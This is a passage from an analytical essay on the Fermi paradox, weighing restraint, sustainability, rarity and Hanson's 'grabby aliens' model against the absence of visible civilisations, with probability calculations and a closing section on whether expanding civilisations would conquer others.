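Ćirković says that the lack of visible empires gives only "weak probabilistic support" to the city-state model. Suppose we start with a 40% probability that civilisations are extremely rare, 40% that they are common but compact, as in the city-state model, and 20% that they are common and expand visibly. We would expect to see nothing under either of the first two hypotheses, and we can assume a 1% chance of seeing nothing under the third. If a search then finds nothing, the probabilities become 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.2%. The search has nearly ruled out common, visible empires, but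 the city-state model and extreme rarity are still equally likely.

Restraint also has to be almost universal. If each of 1,000 civilisations independently stays at home with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Each civilisation would have to stay at home with probability 0.9993 for there to be an even chance that all of them did. Ćirković doubts that catastrophes could have stopped every civilisation, and that doubt applies equally to restraint.

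Weaker restraint would be enough to explain an empty sky if there were fewer civilisations. If ten civilisations each had a 99% chance of staying at home, all ten would do so about 90% of the time. The searches therefore put an upper limit on the number of civilisations multiplied by the chance that each expands, but not on either figure separately. Ten civilisations that each had a one in five chance of expanding would leave the sky empty about as often as 10,000 that each had a one in 5,000 chance.

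The calculation changes if civilisations might all stay at home for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a reason exists, and that otherwise the 1,000 civilisations decide independently as before. The chance of seeing no expansion is then just over 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared reason. Anyone who knew that the 1,000 civilisations existed, and saw no expansion, should be more than 99.9% sure that a shared reason was keeping them at home.

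We may see no other civilisations because interstellar travel is too difficult for anyone, or because they are all hiding from possible enemies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes another possible explanation, from the astrophysicist Sergey Popov. He suggests that civilisations will leave their largest decisions to AI, which would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance.

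Ivliev, an independent researcher, replies that a rational adviser would still recommend some expansion as insurance against disaster. It would also take few resources, since a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in a little over two seconds. Ivliev expects such expansion to consist of small machines that store knowledge and do a little manufacturing, which no survey of waste heat would detect. He still infers from the lack of probes near Earth that no old civilisation of this kind arose within reach. That inference is too strong if Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that a small probe could have gone unnoticed.

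### Scarcity as an explanation

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that Hart based his picture of rapid expansion on human history but left out how such growth tends to end. Exponential growth cannot last, so a civilisation must eventually slow down or collapse, and we might not see it in either case. They call this the Sustainability Solution. Their human examples are the !Kung San of the Kalahari, whose population did not grow exponentially, and Easter Island, where they say the loss of resources contributed to a large fall in population. The Easter Island example is now doubtful, because in 2024 geneticists who had studied the remains of 15 islanders reported no sign of a collapse.

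Slowing down would not by itself keep the Galaxy empty, because a frontier advancing at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light would cross it in a billion years. The slower civilisations would also have to be young, stop expanding almost completely, or spread in a way that leaves gaps. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention a model that leaves gaps, in which some colonies never establish new ones and expansion dies out after a limited number of settlements. This model requires restraint to be common among colonies, but it does not require any civilisation as a whole to refuse to expand. However, if colonies pass on their willingness to expand, the more willing ones will multiply and the gaps may eventually fill.

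The galaxy surveys also limit how long an empire could last. Suppose every galaxy had hosted one Type III civilisation at a random time in the past 10 billion years. For fewer than 1 in 6,200 galaxies to contain one at any given moment, the visible stage would have to last less than about 1.6 million years on average. This is possible, but shorter than most estimates of the time needed to settle a galaxy. Most expansions would therefore have to collapse before filling their galaxies.

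If the Sustainability Solution is right, it undermines the abundance premise for civilisations that collapse, because they would run out of resources despite their advanced technology. They might also attack their neighbours before they collapsed. Civilisations that learned to use resources sustainably fit the premise better, but we cannot tell from the absence of visible civilisations how many there are of each kind.

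### Rarity and distant expanders

Technological species may be very rare. According to Ivliev's summary, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the biological uncertainties are large enough to make it plausible that humanity is alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. The expected number of civilisations can be high even when there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the Galaxy contains a million other civilisations and a 50% chance that it contains none, the expected number is 500,000.

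Ćirković's appeal to 100 billion galaxies does not refute this. If a given galaxy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a technological species, 100 billion galaxies will probably not produce one. Humanity's existence is weak evidence about that chance, because people could only find themselves in a place where such a species had arisen.

In the "grabby aliens" model, civilisations that expand do exist, but they are too far away for us to have seen them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the idea that evolution must complete several very unlikely steps to produce an advanced species. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to

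tⁿ

as long as that chance remains small. Biologists use the same mathematics for cancers that need several mutations. Hanson and colleagues take n to be about 6, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced species should appear in the distant future. By their calculation, more than 99% would appear after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

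Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, which would explain why humanity appeared so early. In their model, these civilisations prevent species like ours from arising in the regions they control. Such species must therefore appear early, in places nobody has reached yet, and from there the sky may well look empty.

An approaching civilisation might still be visible, but the faster it spreads, the less warning we would have. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 10 million years. Since astronomers see no such civilisations, Hanson and colleagues infer that any that exist spread very fast. They estimate that these civilisations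 already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and could reach us in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Like Olson's rare expanders, these civilisations could hold most of the universe even if nearly all others never expanded. Under the model, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming expansive is below about 1 in 10,000. A galaxy with many of Ćirković's city-states would require an even lower chance.

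The model relies heavily on humanity's apparently early arrival. If planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life, perhaps because of violent flares, humanity may not be early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's, whereas it might also evolve on ocean worlds less affected by such problems. They also assume that humanity appeared at a typical time for an expanding civilisation to begin. With only one known technological species, nobody can check either assumption. The model shows that many expanding civilisations could exist even though we see none, but it is weak evidence that they do.

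### From visible expansion to conquest

Astronomers could not infer from waste heat how a civilisation had obtained its stars. A galaxy that settlers had found empty and filled peacefully would look the same as one that a single power had taken from a thousand others. Nor can they infer from the lack of detections whether civilisations wage war. A civilisation that had conquered 1,000 inhabited systems and used all the light of their stars would be using only about one part in 100 million of the Milky Way's starlight, a fraction too small for any survey to detect in another galaxy.

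Even if restraint explains why we see no other civilisations, they may not be peaceful. A civilisation may stay at home because travel is too difficult, and still be ready to attack anyone within reach. One that is hiding from its neighbours might destroy them if it had the chance.

Some expanding civilisations could also have spared Earth on purpose. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens keep Earth as a nature reserve and conceal themselves from its inhabitants. This would be expansion without conquest. Haqq-Misra and Baum think the hypothesis may be untestable until humans begin to explore other stars.

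The grabby aliens model does not settle whether advanced civilisations would engage in conquest either. Hanson and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that civilisations stop expanding when they meet. They also leave open how an expanding civilisation prevents new species from arising. It might use up lifeless planets before anything could evolve on them, or it might seize planets that already had inhabitants, and only the second would be conquest.

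Nobody has conquered Earth in the four billion years that it has had life. This is only weak evidence against conquerors nearby, because an early conquest would probably have prevented humans from evolving to observe it. In the grabby aliens model, any species that sees no other civilisations will find its own planet untouched, however ruthless the expanding civilisations are.
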